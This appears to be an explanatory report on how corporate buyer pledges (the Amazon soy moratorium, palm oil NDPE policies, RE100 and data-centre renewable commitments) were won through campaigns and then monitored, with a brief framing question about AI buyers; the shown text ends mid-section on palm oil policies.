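# Corporate Buyer Pledges on Deforestation and Renewable Energy, and Whether AI Buyers Could Copy Them

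## What a buyers' pledge is and how it can change suppliers

A buyers' pledge is a public promise by companies, called signatories, to buy only from suppliers that meet a stated condition. The best-documented pledges concern farms, plantations and power companies, but companies that pay for access to AI models could in principle make a similar promise about the models' developers. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory's only power over a supplier is usually to buy elsewhere. How much influence this gives the signatory depends on who else is buying.

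In farming, the usual pledge is a zero-deforestation commitment, a company's promise to keep produce from newly cleared forest out of its supply chain. "Newly" normally means after a set cut-off date, so produce from land cleared before then is still eligible. At least 477 companies had made such a commitment by 2017, according to *Criteria for effective zero-deforestation commitments* by Garrett, Levy and colleagues. The paper distinguishes these commitments from certification, in which a scheme supplies detailed criteria and auditors. A commitment may state little more than an intention and leave the company to work out the details. In electricity, the usual pledge is to match all of a company's consumption with renewable power by a given year.

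### From the brand to the grower

Food brands seldom buy directly from farms. Soy farmers sell their beans to traders, companies that buy, process and resell commodities, and much of the crop is then fed to animals raised for meat. A restaurant chain that wants no soy from newly cleared Amazon land therefore has to get the traders to refuse it.

Palm oil's supply chain has more links. Plantations send fruit to a mill, which presses out crude oil, and a refinery processes the oil before it goes to traders and manufacturers. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) mapped this chain for 2018 to 2020. It found 2,644 concessions (areas allotted to companies for planting) and 1,222 mills belonging to 190 company groups. The 75 refineries belonged to only 32 groups, so anyone hoping to influence thousands of growers can start with those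 groups.

These links often change, however. A refining group dealt with an average of 138 mills a year, and each link had only a 47% chance of lasting into the next year. Mill ownership hardly changed. This matters because a signatory can apply its rule to a supplier either by owning it or by threatening to buy elsewhere, and the threat reaches much further. Stigler and colleagues found that 38% of mills with an identified owner belonged to a company with a zero-deforestation commitment, while 86% of mills with identified refining customers sold mainly to companies with one, though they could identify such customers for only about a third of all mills.

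### From the data centre to the power plant

Electricity has a similar supply chain. A data-centre owner usually buys from a utility, the utility runs power plants or buys from them, and developers build the plants. But power from wind farms and coal plants mixes on the grid, and a customer's meter can't distinguish between them, so buyers and sellers rely on records to track who bought which power.

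That record is the renewable energy certificate, which shows that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of renewable power. The plant's owner can sell it separately from the power. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats the certificate as a property right. Under EPA's *Renewable Energy Certificate Monetization*, only the certificate's holder may claim to use the renewable power, so a plant owner who sells it gives up that claim. A certificate sold without the electricity is "unbundled" and, according to EPA's *Retail RECs*, delivers no power. A company can keep its existing contract with a coal-burning utility and buy certificates to match its electricity use.

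A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output at an agreed price. It lets a data-centre owner buy directly from the developer instead of through the utility, and the developer can sign it before the plant is built and use it to seek a bank loan. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2026) describes an intermediate option, the green tariff, in which the utility signs the agreement with a renewable generator and resells the power from a new plant to its customers.

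Companies use all of these. RE100 is a coalition of companies that have promised to run entirely on renewable electricity. According to Climate Group's *2024 RE100 Annual disclosure report* (2025), unbundled certificates made up 39% of the renewable power that RE100 members reported buying or generating, and power purchase agreements made up 27%.

### Four cases

Most of the evidence on buyers' pledges in these two fields comes from four cases.

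| Pledge | What signatories promised | Who signed | When | Suppliers concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon soy moratorium | Not to buy or finance soy from Amazon land cleared after July 2008 | Traders buying about 90% of the Amazon's soy | 2006; most left in early 2026 | Soy farmers in the Brazilian Amazon |
| Palm oil NDPE policies | No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation | Almost 300 companies, from growers and refiners to brands | First pledges 2011–2012, most 2013–2014 | Plantations and mills, chiefly in Indonesia and Malaysia |
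| Data-centre owners' pledges | To run data centres on renewable power | Large internet and software companies | From the early 2010s | Utilities and power developers |
| RE100 | 100% renewable electricity by 2050 at the latest | More than 400 companies across many industries | From 2014 | Utilities and power developers in some 140 markets |

The soy terms come from *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026). The cut-off date falls after the start of the pact because the parties moved it to a later date from July 2006. An NDPE policy is the palm oil version of the zero-deforestation commitment, and it also covers peatland and the treatment of people. The count of companies comes from *Goal-Based Private Sustainability Governance and Its Paradoxes*. The dates come from Stigler and colleagues, who add that every company with a commitment in their data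 was carrying it out by 2018. The environmental non-profit Climate Group launched RE100 in New York with CDP, which collects companies' environmental data (World Economic Forum, *Supporting major companies to run on renewable energy by 2050*). Climate Group's *Unlocking corporate leadership on renewables* (2026) puts the members' combined electricity consumption at more than 500 terawatt-hours a year. The two electricity cases overlap because Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, belong to RE100.

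### Compliance, additional effect, coverage and leakage

Compliance means that signatories and their suppliers meet the pledge's condition. A plantation that sells to a signatory complies if it has cleared no forest since the cut-off date, even if it stopped clearing in 1995 and its manager does not know about the pledge.

A pledge's additional effect is the change in supplier behaviour that would not have happened without it. A farmer who drops plans to clear a new field because no trader will buy beans from it counts towards this effect, but the 1995 plantation does not. In years when few growers are clearing forest for any reason, nearly everyone complies, so a company can have an excellent record even if its pledge changed nothing. Stigler and colleagues conclude roughly this about Indonesian palm oil.

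Coverage is the share of a market's purchases made by signatories. If a port ships 100 cargoes of soy a year and signatories buy 60, coverage at that port is 60%. A pledge can have many signatories and still have low coverage. RE100 had 442 members in May 2025, but the 405 that reported data used only about 2% of the electricity generated worldwide. Garrett and colleagues looked at 250 companies with great influence over tropical forests and found that 52 of them, with 27% of the group's total company value, had a zero-deforestation commitment in 2016. Coverage also depends on which market is measured. Companies with commitments held about 83% of palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia by 2020, but that figure doesn't measure their share of the world's vegetable oil purchases.

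Leakage is harm that moves to places, products or buyers outside the pledge. Garrett and colleagues describe a farmer who plants soy on fields cleared before the cut-off date and puts cattle on land cleared after it. The soy is still eligible, even though the farmer has cleared forest for the cattle. They therefore judge a commitment at three scales, from smallest to largest: whether the company's own direct and indirect suppliers stop clearing, whether every producer of that commodity in the region stops, and whether those producers stop without clearing rising elsewhere.

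### The arithmetic of coverage

A simple model shows why coverage, the signatories' share of demand, matters so much. It assumes that buyers can tell compliant goods from non-compliant ones, that goods can move freely between buyers, and that total supply equals total demand. Signatories refuse non-compliant goods, and all other buyers willingly accept them. If *n* is the non-compliant share of supply and *c* is the coverage, non-signatories hold 1 − *c* of demand and can absorb all the non-compliant goods as long as *n* is no larger than 1 − *c*. If *n* is larger, only the excess, *n* − (1 − *c*), goes without a buyer.

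The numbers below are invented. The market trades 100 units, of which 30 are non-compliant.

| | Coverage 90% | Coverage 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant output | 30 | 30 |
| Demand from non-signatories | 10 | 55 |
| Non-compliant output with no buyer | 20 | 0 |
| Compliant goods that signatories want | 90 | 45 |
| Compliant goods available | 70 | 70 |

At 90% coverage, two thirds of the non-compliant output has no buyer, but at 45%, all of it sells. In that case, the pledge has no additional effect even if every signatory keeps it, because compliant units go to the companies that asked for them and non-compliant units go to the companies that didn't.

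The threshold in this example is 70%. Non-compliant suppliers lose no sales as coverage rises from 45% to 70%, but each further point leaves one more unit unsold. The effect reverses when signatories leave. Rausch and colleagues expect that departures from individual soy commitments could split the market into parallel supply chains, one for farms without recent clearing and one for the rest. The threshold also rises as more suppliers comply. Once only 5% of supply is non-compliant, coverage has to exceed 95% before any of that supply goes unsold.

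The table also shows that at 90% coverage, signatories want 20 more compliant units than exist. They can buy less, stop looking closely at what they buy, or bid up the price, which rewards growers who switch to compliant production. Garrett and colleagues point out that higher prices can also make farming profitable where it wasn't before, so the risk of leakage may rise with coverage until the pledge covers the entire market.

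Real goods are harder to separate than the model assumes. Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026) reports that the campaign group Mighty Earth found subsidiaries of First Borneo Group clearing forest in Indonesian Borneo. Satellites detected more than 3,600 hectares of forest loss in areas linked to those companies between 2023 and 2025. The group has no mill of its own in some of the regions where it is expanding, so fruit from there would have to go through another company's mill. A signatory that cannot separate this fruit from the rest may buy it unknowingly, making real coverage lower than it looks. If the signatory stops buying from the mill altogether, compliant growers who supply it also lose a customer.

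Applied to electricity, the model predicts little effect. RE100's reporting members account for 2% of world generation, and the other 98% of demand is more than enough to use all the electricity from coal and gas. Signatories may account for a larger share on a grid where many data centres cluster, but if they only buy certificates from existing wind farms and dams, the certificates change owners and no plant runs differently. Certificates in the US voluntary market do not appear scarce, since they cost little more than $2 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to S&P Global. Any additional effect has to come mainly from new plants, which is why long contracts with developers matter. According to the World Economic Forum, corporate demand is intended to increase the supply of renewable power and make it cheaper through economies of scale.

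### What the arithmetic leaves out

The soy moratorium did better than the model would predict. It covered about 90% of the Amazon's soy crop, so buyers who hadn't signed could have taken up to a tenth of the crop from newly cleared land. But Rausch and colleagues report that clearing for new soy fell to nearly zero. Stricter public enforcement helped, but suppliers also respond to factors that a count of current buyers leaves out.

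A pledge could change suppliers through price. A signatory can pay a premium for compliant goods however much of the market the pledge covers, and a supplier may then change even though it could still sell its old output. There is little sign of this in the forest cases. *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders* (2026) found almost no price differentiation for producers. Rausch and colleagues compared soy markets under the moratorium with nearby regions outside it and detected no systematic difference in the average price farmers received, although an average could hide lower prices for a few farms.

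Fear of later exclusion probably counts for more. Clearing forest is an investment in many years of harvests, and the grower has to guess who will be buying in a decade. In another invented example, a cleared field is worth 100 if its crop always finds a buyer and 40 if buyers later exclude it, and clearing and planting cost 80. A grower who is sure of a buyer gains 20 by clearing. If there is an even chance of exclusion, the field is worth 70 on average, which is less than the cost, so the grower leaves the forest standing even though non-signatories would buy the crop today. Stigler and colleagues raise this possibility for Indonesian growers who are under no commitment now but may later need a buyer who is, though their checks could neither confirm it nor rule it out. A permanent cut-off date strengthens the fear. Landowners can eventually regularise a breach of Brazil's Forest Code, the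 national law on clearing private land, but land cleared after July 2008 stayed ineligible under the moratorium indefinitely. Rausch and colleagues argue that this made such land less attractive to soy producers.

Reputation can extend a pledge's influence beyond its signatories, since a trader that has promised nothing may still refuse a shipment that would embarrass its largest customer. But reputation can also weaken a pledge because, as Garrett and colleagues note, a company may enjoy the reputational benefit of a commitment even if it misses the goal or nobody can verify whether it met it.

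Finally, a law may follow the pledge and bind the companies that never signed. The European Union's deforestation regulation, which lawmakers have since weakened and delayed, bars imports of palm oil, soy and other goods from land deforested after 2020. In the example with 45% coverage, a law that stopped half of the non-signatories' demand from going to non-compliant goods would leave 27.5 units of demand for 30 units of non-compliant output, so some of that output would go unsold. Lawmakers can also discourage pledges. Mato Grosso and other Brazilian states withdrew tax incentives from companies whose sourcing rules went further than the law, and in early 2026 most of the traders left the soy moratorium.

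## Winning the first commitments: Greenpeace's campaigns against brands

Greenpeace, an environmental organisation that combines research with protest, ran most of the campaigns behind the early pledges. Its campaigners generally traced the harm to a company that shoppers knew, published the evidence, and then asked the company to change what it bought. Someone also had to offer the company a practical way to do this, such as a partner that could check its suppliers.

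The campaigners started with well-known companies because the companies closer to the forest had little to fear from the public. According to Amazon Rainforest News (2009), Greenpeace judged during the soy campaign that Brazil's government could do little to stop clearing in remote areas, and that the average person had never heard of traders such as Cargill and Bunge. The traders' customers, however, were often household names.

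Those customers could be small buyers. McFall, Rodehau and Wofford (2017), in *The Amazon Soy Moratorium*, put McDonald's share of soy purchases from Brazil at less than 0.5%. Nestlé said it used 0.7% of the world's palm oil, according to a Financial Times case study (2012). With shares that small, either company could have changed suppliers without leaving any non-compliant goods unsold. A campaign against one brand could therefore matter only if the brand brought other buyers with it, or if suppliers expected other buyers to follow.

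| Target | Campaign launched | Concession | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, then the soy traders | 6 April 2006 | Traders agree to a moratorium, 24 July 2006 | 3½ months |
| Nestlé | 17 March 2010 | New palm oil policy, 17 May 2010 | 2 months |
| Wilmar | June 2013 | NDPE policy, 5 December 2013 | About 6 months |
| Facebook | Early 2010 | Joint announcement with Greenpeace, 15 December 2011 | 20 months to 2 years |
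| Apple | April 2012 | Plan for coal-free data centres, 17 May 2012 | About 1 month |
| Amazon | April 2014 | Commitment to 100% renewable energy, 19 November 2014 | 7 months |

The launch dates are somewhat arbitrary, because Greenpeace had already criticised Apple in 2011 and Amazon in 2012, and campaigners had targeted Wilmar many times before 2013.

### McDonald's and the soy traders, 2006

In 2003 Greenpeace began investigating what McDonald's fed its chickens. Its researchers used satellite images, aerial surveillance and government shipping documents to trace soy from the Amazon, according to Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database. On 6 April 2006 Greenpeace published the results in *Eating up the Amazon*, a report that named the traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM and identified McDonald's as their customer. The same day, activists dressed as chickens chained themselves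 to the furniture in McDonald's restaurants across seven British cities. Six hours later Keith Kenny, the senior director of quality assurance at McDonald's Europe, phoned Greenpeace to negotiate.

McDonald's agreed to take Amazon soy out of its chicken feed. McFall and colleagues report that the company also began recruiting other companies, which surprised Greenpeace. British supermarkets including ASDA and Waitrose joined McDonald's in asking Cargill to prove that its soy did not come from newly cleared land. McDonald's also led a group of European importers that later became the European Soy Customer Group, according to Human Wrongs Watch's *The Amazon Soya Moratorium* (2015).

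Cargill held out longer. On 29 April sixty activists chained themselves to its unloading equipment in Amsterdam. In May the company published a rebuttal, arguing that soy occupied little of the Amazon and that its own business was helping to develop the region. It refused Greenpeace's demands at a meeting in mid-May. Farmers around Santarém, where Cargill had a river port, took its side and drove around with stickers telling Greenpeace to go home. But by the end of May Cargill had contacted Greenpeace to open negotiations. On 24 July the traders agreed that for two years they would not buy soy from newly cleared Amazon land.

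This reversal is good evidence that outside pressure mattered. A company that already planned to refuse soy from newly cleared forest would have had little reason to publish a defence of its business there. It is harder to separate the effects of the protests and the customers' demands, because Cargill faced both in the same weeks. John Sauven, Greenpeace's campaigns director, gave much of the credit to the customers. He recalled in the Taipei Times (2006) that British buyers had phoned Cargill to complain before he met its executives in May, though his colleagues were also shutting down its European headquarters during the meeting. Sauven still needed McDonald's as an ally then, so he had some reason to be generous. But Brazilian researchers with no such reason agree that the customers were important. In *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk*, Rajão, Valdiones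 and colleagues (2026) write that the campaign nearly set off a widespread boycott by major buyers, especially in Europe.

The demand was also simple and fairly easy to meet. Paulo Adario, who led Greenpeace's Amazon campaign, called simplicity "the key ingredient". According to McFall and colleagues, forest clearing accounted for nearly 30% of soy expansion in the two years before the pact. The rest was on pasture and other land that farmers had already cleared, so the traders could accept the rule and keep buying from most new fields. The pact's two-year limit made it even easier to accept. Sauven thought two years was far too short, and worried that companies would go back to their old suppliers once the attention had passed.

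### Nestlé and KitKat, 2010

Greenpeace's next big target was the chocolate maker Nestlé, which bought palm oil from Sinar Mas, Indonesia's largest producer. Greenpeace accused Sinar Mas of clearing rainforest and peatland for its plantations. Unilever, another consumer goods company, had already dropped Sinar Mas in December 2009 over similar accusations, according to Bizcommunity's *Nestle drops Indonesian company* (2010). Nestlé therefore couldn't easily argue that a large buyer had no alternative to Sinar Mas.

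On 17 March 2010 Greenpeace published a report on Nestlé's palm oil, held protests at its sites in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and released a video in which a bored office worker opens a KitKat and bites into an orangutan's finger. Nestlé announced almost at once that it had replaced Sinar Mas as a palm oil supplier, but it did not credit the campaign. It said it had "recently" stopped buying directly from the company after its own investigation, according to Forbes' *Nestle drops Indonesian palm oil supplier* (2010).

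If that is true, the decision to cancel the contract came before the video. Nestlé said it had bought from Sinar Mas only for its factories in Indonesia (IndustryWeek, *Nestle drops Indonesian supplier after Greenpeace demonstration*). But even without the contract, oil from the same plantations could still reach Nestlé through traders. The day after the launch, Greenpeace asked those traders to drop Sinar Mas as well (Prameshwari, Ekawati and Tisnabudi, Jakarta Globe, 2010).

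Nestlé's response made the campaign bigger. The company got YouTube to remove the video on copyright grounds, so Greenpeace posted it on another site, where it drew 78,500 views within hours. Nestlé also threatened to delete posts on its Facebook page that used an altered KitKat logo, which brought more criticism. Within a few months, 200,000 people had sent protest emails, according to RepRisk's *Global NGO campaign targets relationship with controversial palm oil supplier* (2016). Marc Schaedeli, of Nestlé's risk management department, later listed the company's errors in *Crisis Communication @ Nestlé* (2012), a presentation to other risk specialists. They included the attempt to remove the video, the deletion of critical comments, and "lack of transparency and apparent unconcern".

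On 17 May Nestlé promised to exclude any company that owned or managed "high risk plantations or farms linked to deforestation". It also hired The Forest Trust, a Geneva non-profit that helps companies trace and audit their suppliers, to check its supply chain. According to the Financial Times, The Forest Trust also helped Nestlé deal with Greenpeace.

Nestlé's own investigation might explain why it dropped one supplier in March, but not the much broader policy it adopted in May. Until then, Nestlé had defended its right to buy from any supplier that followed the rules of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, an organisation of companies and non-profits that sets standards for the industry. Jonathan Wootliff, a consultant on corporate accountability, pointed this out in *Greenpeace victory is a good lesson for oil palm sector and govt* (2010) and described the new policy as an admission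 that following those rules was no longer enough. The timing is also consistent with the campaign having prompted the change. Within days of its launch, Nestlé's head of operations, José Lopez, said he expected to remove the remaining Sinar Mas oil by mid-May if Greenpeace's allegations proved correct (The Guardian's *Nestlé sets timetable for palm oil decision* (2010)). Of the decisions in the forest cases, the May policy is probably the one that a single campaign did most to bring about.

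Its immediate effect on other companies was mixed. Sinar Mas denied that its plantations damaged the environment. Cargill was still buying from Sinar Mas in May, according to Greenpeace's *Nestle to Stop Using Products From Rainforest Destruction* (2010). Burger King stopped buying from Sinar Mas later that year.

### Wilmar, 2013

Wilmar, a trader based in Singapore, was a much larger target. It processed or traded more than 45% of the world's palm oil, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2013). European and American shoppers had little reason to know its name, though many of the companies it supplied were familiar to them.

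The fullest account of what happened is Grist's *48 hours that changed the future of rainforests*, which draws on interviews with several of the people involved, though not with Wilmar's chief executive, Kuok Khoon Hong. In June 2013 smoke from forest fires was choking Singapore. Glenn Hurowitz, the founder of a small campaign group, Forest Heroes, went on Bloomberg Television and blamed Wilmar because it was the world's largest buyer of palm oil. Kuok's wife saw the interview and asked him about it. Kuok wrote to Hurowitz to object, and they began to meet.

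Hurowitz could explain the problem but had no detailed plan for solving it, so Wilmar turned to Scott Poynton, the head of the Forest Trust, which had already helped Nestlé. Jeremy Goon, Wilmar's chief sustainability officer, told Grist that Kuok had decided by July or August. But Kuok wanted the rest of the industry to act with him, and months of talks within the Roundtable produced no agreement.

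Greenpeace increased the pressure in October, when it published a report on Wilmar and its activists broke into one of the company's plantations. In November it compared the palm oil policies of Wilmar's customers. Ferrero and Unilever had just made new commitments, and Mondelēz had made a weaker one. Greenpeace's *Major brands exposing consumers to 'dirty' palm oil* (2013) criticised Procter & Gamble and Reckitt Benckiser for their sourcing policies and Colgate-Palmolive for missing its own deadlines.

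At the end of November Kuok said he was ready to sign, then told Hurowitz he would do so only if other palm oil companies did too. Hurowitz replied with a photograph of protesters outside the headquarters of Kellogg's, which was starting a joint venture with Wilmar, and warned that all of Wilmar's customers would soon face protests too. On 4 December Kuok made a last offer to sign if Unilever would support him.

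Despite its own new commitment, Unilever had spent months urging Wilmar not to act alone, because it wanted an agreement across the whole industry. Hurowitz and Poynton nevertheless emailed its chief executive for help that night, and the next morning they met Marc Engel, its head of procurement. Engel couldn't sign the policy for Unilever, but the company was about to buy a large quantity of palm oil, and he offered to make Wilmar's share of the contract conditional on its adopting the policy. Kuok accepted by phone, and Wilmar published its NDPE policy just before midnight.

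The participants disagree about why Kuok made the commitment. Greenpeace announced that Wilmar had acted "in response to pressure" from campaigners and consumers. Goon told Grist that Hurowitz's photograph had very little to do with the decision. Poynton (2014), in *Chapeau Wilmar*, credited Kuok's own values. He argued that the company had not caved in, because campaigners had targeted it many times before without this result. All of them had an interest in their version: campaigners need victories, Kuok had openly worried about appearing to give in to them, and Poynton's organisation worked with companies for a living. Even so, Poynton accepted that the campaigns had caught Kuok's attention.

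Kuok publicly gave a commercial explanation, saying that Wilmar's customers wanted "traceable, deforestation-free palm oil" and that the company intended to supply it (*Giant palm oil trader commits to ending deforestation*). Goon made a similar argument the following year in *How do we collaborate to curb deforestation?* (2014), pointing out that many manufacturers had set themselves deadlines between 2015 and 2020 to buy only sustainable products. This explanation partly overlaps with the campaign's influence, because campaigners had been pressing manufacturers to adopt such policies.

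Kuok's convictions may well explain why he was willing to change by August, but not why he announced it in December. By then several large customers had moved and Unilever had offered a contract. Poynton had asked Greenpeace to wait until 5 December, and it had a new campaign ready if Wilmar published nothing by that date. The pressure probably brought the policy forward, even if Kuok would have adopted one eventually. Other traders soon followed. A year later, Poynton repeated Hurowitz's estimate that 96% of the palm oil industry had more or less done the same.

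### Facebook's coal power, 2010–2011

A food company can drop a palm oil supplier within weeks, but a data centre depends on the local grid. Facebook announced in early 2010 that it would build one in Prineville, Oregon. The area offered cool nights, dry air and generous tax breaks, but the local power company relied on coal (Associated Press, *Facebook sides with Greenpeace to unfriend coal*, The Blaze, 2011). Greenpeace asked Facebook to plan to be coal-free by 2021 and to educate its users about the issue, among other things (The Nation, *Tell Facebook to Unfriend Coal*). This demand was broader than the one it had made of the soy traders and allowed more time.

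Facebook was vulnerable because Greenpeace could organise the company's users on Facebook itself, where it eventually signed up 700,000 supporters. Facebook first said that it had no control over how its power company generated electricity. Gary Cook, a Greenpeace analyst, replied that the Oregon data centre would use as much power as 30,000 to 40,000 homes, which gave Facebook plenty of influence over its supplier. According to Planetsave, he also reminded the company that Nestlé and Burger King had changed their palm oil purchases. In April 2011 Greenpeace gave Facebook an F for its choice of data-centre sites and set a deadline of Earth Day, 22 April, which Facebook let pass.

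On 15 December 2011 Greenpeace and Facebook announced a truce. Facebook agreed to favour future sites with access to clean energy, and to talk to its utilities about supplying more of it. Eco-Business' *Greenpeace declares victory over Facebook data centers* noted that the agreement had few measurable goals and included projects that Facebook had already started. A Facebook spokesman wouldn't say whether the company was willing to pay more for clean power, or how long the change would take (Mother Jones' *Facebook Goes Green?* (2011)).

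The campaign very likely produced this agreement, since Facebook signed it jointly with Greenpeace and promised to press the utilities it had earlier claimed it couldn't influence. But Greenpeace ended a campaign of nearly two years in return for only a stated preference for renewable energy and a promise of talks.

### Apple's solar farms, 2012

Greenpeace's campaign against Apple appeared to succeed faster than any of the others. In April 2012 Greenpeace criticised the company for powering its new data centre in Maiden, North Carolina, with electricity from Duke Energy, a utility that burned coal. It made videos imitating Apple's advertising, in which coal dust showered fashionable young people using Macs and iPhones. On 15 May activists barricaded themselves inside a giant model iPod at Apple's headquarters. Two days later Apple announced that all three of its data centres would run without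 coal, and that Maiden would do so by the end of the year.

The details of Apple's plan make it implausible that the company changed course in two days. Apple planned to generate 60% of Maiden's power itself, using fuel cells and two solar farms of about 100 acres each, and to buy the rest from renewable producers nearby (MacRumors' *Apple's Data Centers to Be Powered by 100% Renewable Energy* (2012)). It had already announced one of the solar farms. Its chief financial officer told Reuters that it would build the other on land it had bought near the data centre (reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple's NC and Oregon data centers to use 100 percent renewable energy* (2012)). When Greenpeace published its criticism in April, an Apple spokeswoman replied that a new data centre in Oregon would run entirely on renewable power (eWeek).

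Alison van Diggelen, who covered the dispute for the Californian public broadcaster KQED, concluded in *Shrinking the Carbon Footprint of the Cloud* that Apple must have been developing its plans for many months, and that the campaign had probably nudged the company to say more about them. That seems right, although Greenpeace had been criticising Apple's use of coal since April 2011, and that earlier criticism may have influenced the decision to build a second solar farm.

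Apple had also promised more than its plans would deliver. When Greenpeace reassessed the company in July, *How Clean is Your Cloud?* (Cook, 2012) pointed out that two of its three data centres were in regions that got 50–60% of their power from coal. Apple would have to invest a great deal more or buy its electricity from cleaner sources before it could call them coal-free.

### Amazon and the "Clicking Clean" scorecards, 2014

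By 2014 Google, Facebook and Apple had promised to move to renewable power, so Greenpeace could embarrass companies that hadn't by comparing them with their competitors. In April it published the first of its "Clicking Clean" reports, which graded internet companies on their energy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other businesses, received failing grades for transparency and for its commitment to and use of renewable energy (DiBenedetto (2014), in *Greenpeace Slams Amazon on Dirty Energy Use*). Greenpeace estimated that only 15% of AWS's energy was clean. Amazon disputed the report's accuracy but published no energy figures that would have let anyone check it.

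On 19 November Amazon announced a "long-term commitment" to run entirely on renewable energy. Greenpeace called it a potential breakthrough but complained about the lack of detail, as AWSInsider (2014) reported. In its next scorecard, in May 2015, Greenpeace still gave the company an F for transparency. Amazon had made the same promise as its competitors but still withheld the information customers would need to check whether it was keeping it.

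Some of those customers then took up the complaint. In June 2015, nineteen businesses that used AWS, including Tumblr and the Huffington Post, sent it a letter asking it to disclose its carbon footprint and its progress on energy, according to Fortune (2015). Netflix, one of AWS's largest customers, had said the week before that it wanted its data-centre providers to commit to 100% clean energy, even if only by buying certificates. These businesses could in principle move their computing elsewhere, which gave them a kind of influence that Greenpeace's supporters lacked. But they sent the letter seven months after Amazon made its promise, so it can't have been the cause.

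It is difficult to say what prompted Amazon to act. The timing is consistent with pressure from Greenpeace's scorecard, but also with competition from Google and Microsoft for customers who cared about energy. Green America, another non-profit, started its own campaign against Amazon in 2014 and later claimed credit for some of the company's renewable energy projects (Green America's *Amazon Responds to Pressure to Clean Up Its Cloud* (2020)).

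### Cheaper power, nervous investors and companies that held out

Falling costs could explain some of the electricity promises. Solar and wind power became much cheaper during these years, and a company that thought prices would keep falling could promise 100% renewable energy without expecting to pay much for it. An open-ended promise like Amazon's was especially safe, because the company could wait for lower prices. But gradually falling costs don't explain why Facebook settled when it did, and they can't explain the commitments on soy and palm oil.

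The evidence for investor pressure is weaker. Facebook was preparing to sell shares to the public when it settled its dispute with Greenpeace. It may have wanted to end an embarrassing dispute before the sale, but only the timing suggests this. At Nestlé, Schaedeli treated the KitKat affair as a threat to the company's reputation and brands, and the mistakes he listed were about how it dealt with the public.

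These campaigns are also well known because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such campaigns fail. Several had failed to move Wilmar before 2013. About a year after Wilmar adopted its policy, Grist reported that Kraft still refused to commit to deforestation-free palm oil. Burger King, which had dropped Sinar Mas in 2010, and McDonald's, which had started negotiating over soy within six hours, required nothing beyond the Roundtable's certification.

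## Writing the pledge and checking that it is kept

A company that has promised not to buy from newly cleared land needs a rule precise enough to apply to a particular farm, so that its purchasing staff know which cargoes to refuse. It also needs someone to check that suppliers and buyers follow the rule. The soy traders adopted a single rule for the whole trade. Palm oil companies each wrote their own policy under the common name NDPE. RE100's members choose their own deadlines, but Climate Group and CDP write the definitions and do the scoring.

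| | Soy moratorium | NDPE policies | RE100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | No buying or financing of soy from newly cleared Amazon land | No palm oil from newly cleared forest or peatland, or from producers that exploit people | Renewable power to match all the electricity a member uses |
| Date | Land cleared after July 2006, later July 2008 | A cut-off date in each company's policy | A target year, normally 2040 or earlier for new members |
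| Who has to comply | Farms that sell to signatory traders | The signatory's own plantations and all its suppliers | The member itself |
| Who checks | A joint working group | Each company, with campaigners reporting breaches | CDP, using data from members |
| Consequence of a breach | Traders refuse the whole farm's soy | The buyer suspends the supplier and may later readmit it | A lower public score and, rarely, a request to withdraw |

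The pledges differ most in who can break them. A soy farmer who plants on newly cleared land breaks the moratorium's rule and loses customers. Under RE100, only the member company can break the pledge. Its utility can keep burning coal, and the member can still reach 100% renewable electricity by buying enough renewable power or certificates elsewhere in the same market.

### One list for every soy trader

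The traders' original ban covered soy from land cleared after 24 July 2006, the day they announced the pact. They kept that date until the 2013/14 crop, then replaced it with 22 July 2008 to match the cut-off in Brazil's revised Forest Code of 2012. This gave farmers a single date to remember, but it also made land cleared between the two dates eligible. Some people later wanted to move the date again, to 2020, to match the European Union's deforestation regulation. Rausch and colleagues object that this could lead landowners to expect further amnesties. They are probably right, since anyone who had seen the date move twice might clear forest and wait for it to move again.

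A joint body, the Soy Working Group, ran the moratorium. Its members came from the two trade associations whose companies had signed, from environmental organisations such as Greenpeace and WWF-Brazil, and from government. Agrosatélite's *Soy Moratorium*, a report by the company that did the satellite monitoring, describes the group as responsible for both the pact's governance and its daily operation. Each year's check went roughly as follows:

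1. Agrosatélite mapped the Amazon's soy fields from satellite images. In most years the group looked for breaches only in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy.
2. It laid this map over PRODES, the government's satellite record of forest clearing, to find soy on land cleared after the cut-off date.
3. The group matched those fields to farms using the Rural Environmental Registry, a public register of property boundaries, along with field visits.
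4. It drew up a list of the farms in breach, which traders had to consult before buying.
5. Auditors then examined the traders' purchases. Imaflora, a Brazilian non-profit, coordinated these audits.

Much of this cost the traders little because the state had already built the clearing record and the property registry. The ban was also harder to dispute because neither system belonged to the traders or to Greenpeace. In Mato Grosso, the pact reduced clearing only where the group monitored fields or where farms were on the registry.

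By 2020 the working group had found 64,316 hectares of soy that broke the rule. This was 1.4% of the Amazon's soy area and accounted for 1.2% of the region's forest clearing. The 1.4% makes compliance look slightly better than it was, because the total includes fields that were already growing soy when the pact began. According to Agrosatélite, the Amazon's soy area grew by an average of 324,000 hectares a year after the 2007/08 crop. Roughly 3 million hectares were therefore new, and about 2% of those broke the rule.

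Compliance later declined. By 2023 growers had planted about 250,000 hectares of soy on land cleared after July 2008, nearly four times as much as in the earlier count, while the total soy area had grown by only about 60%. These fields still made up little more than 3% of the crop, and buyers outside the pact could easily have bought all the soy grown on them.

The checks also had gaps. A farm in a municipality with little soy could be left off the map. A farmer whose farm was on the list might try to sell beans under a neighbour's name. Satellites cannot detect this, so an auditor would have to find it in the paperwork. The rule also did not cover land that farmers cleared for cattle.

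### Palm oil policies, mill lists and grievance files

Palm oil has no equivalent of the working group, so each company writes its own NDPE policy. The policy starts with the three promises in its name and normally extends them to every supplier. Chandra (2024), in *How well does the implementation of corporate zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia align*, says a full policy should also commit the company to tracing its oil to the mill and then to the plantation. The company should also help smallholders and high-risk mills comply, let outsiders file complaints, and publish what it does about them.

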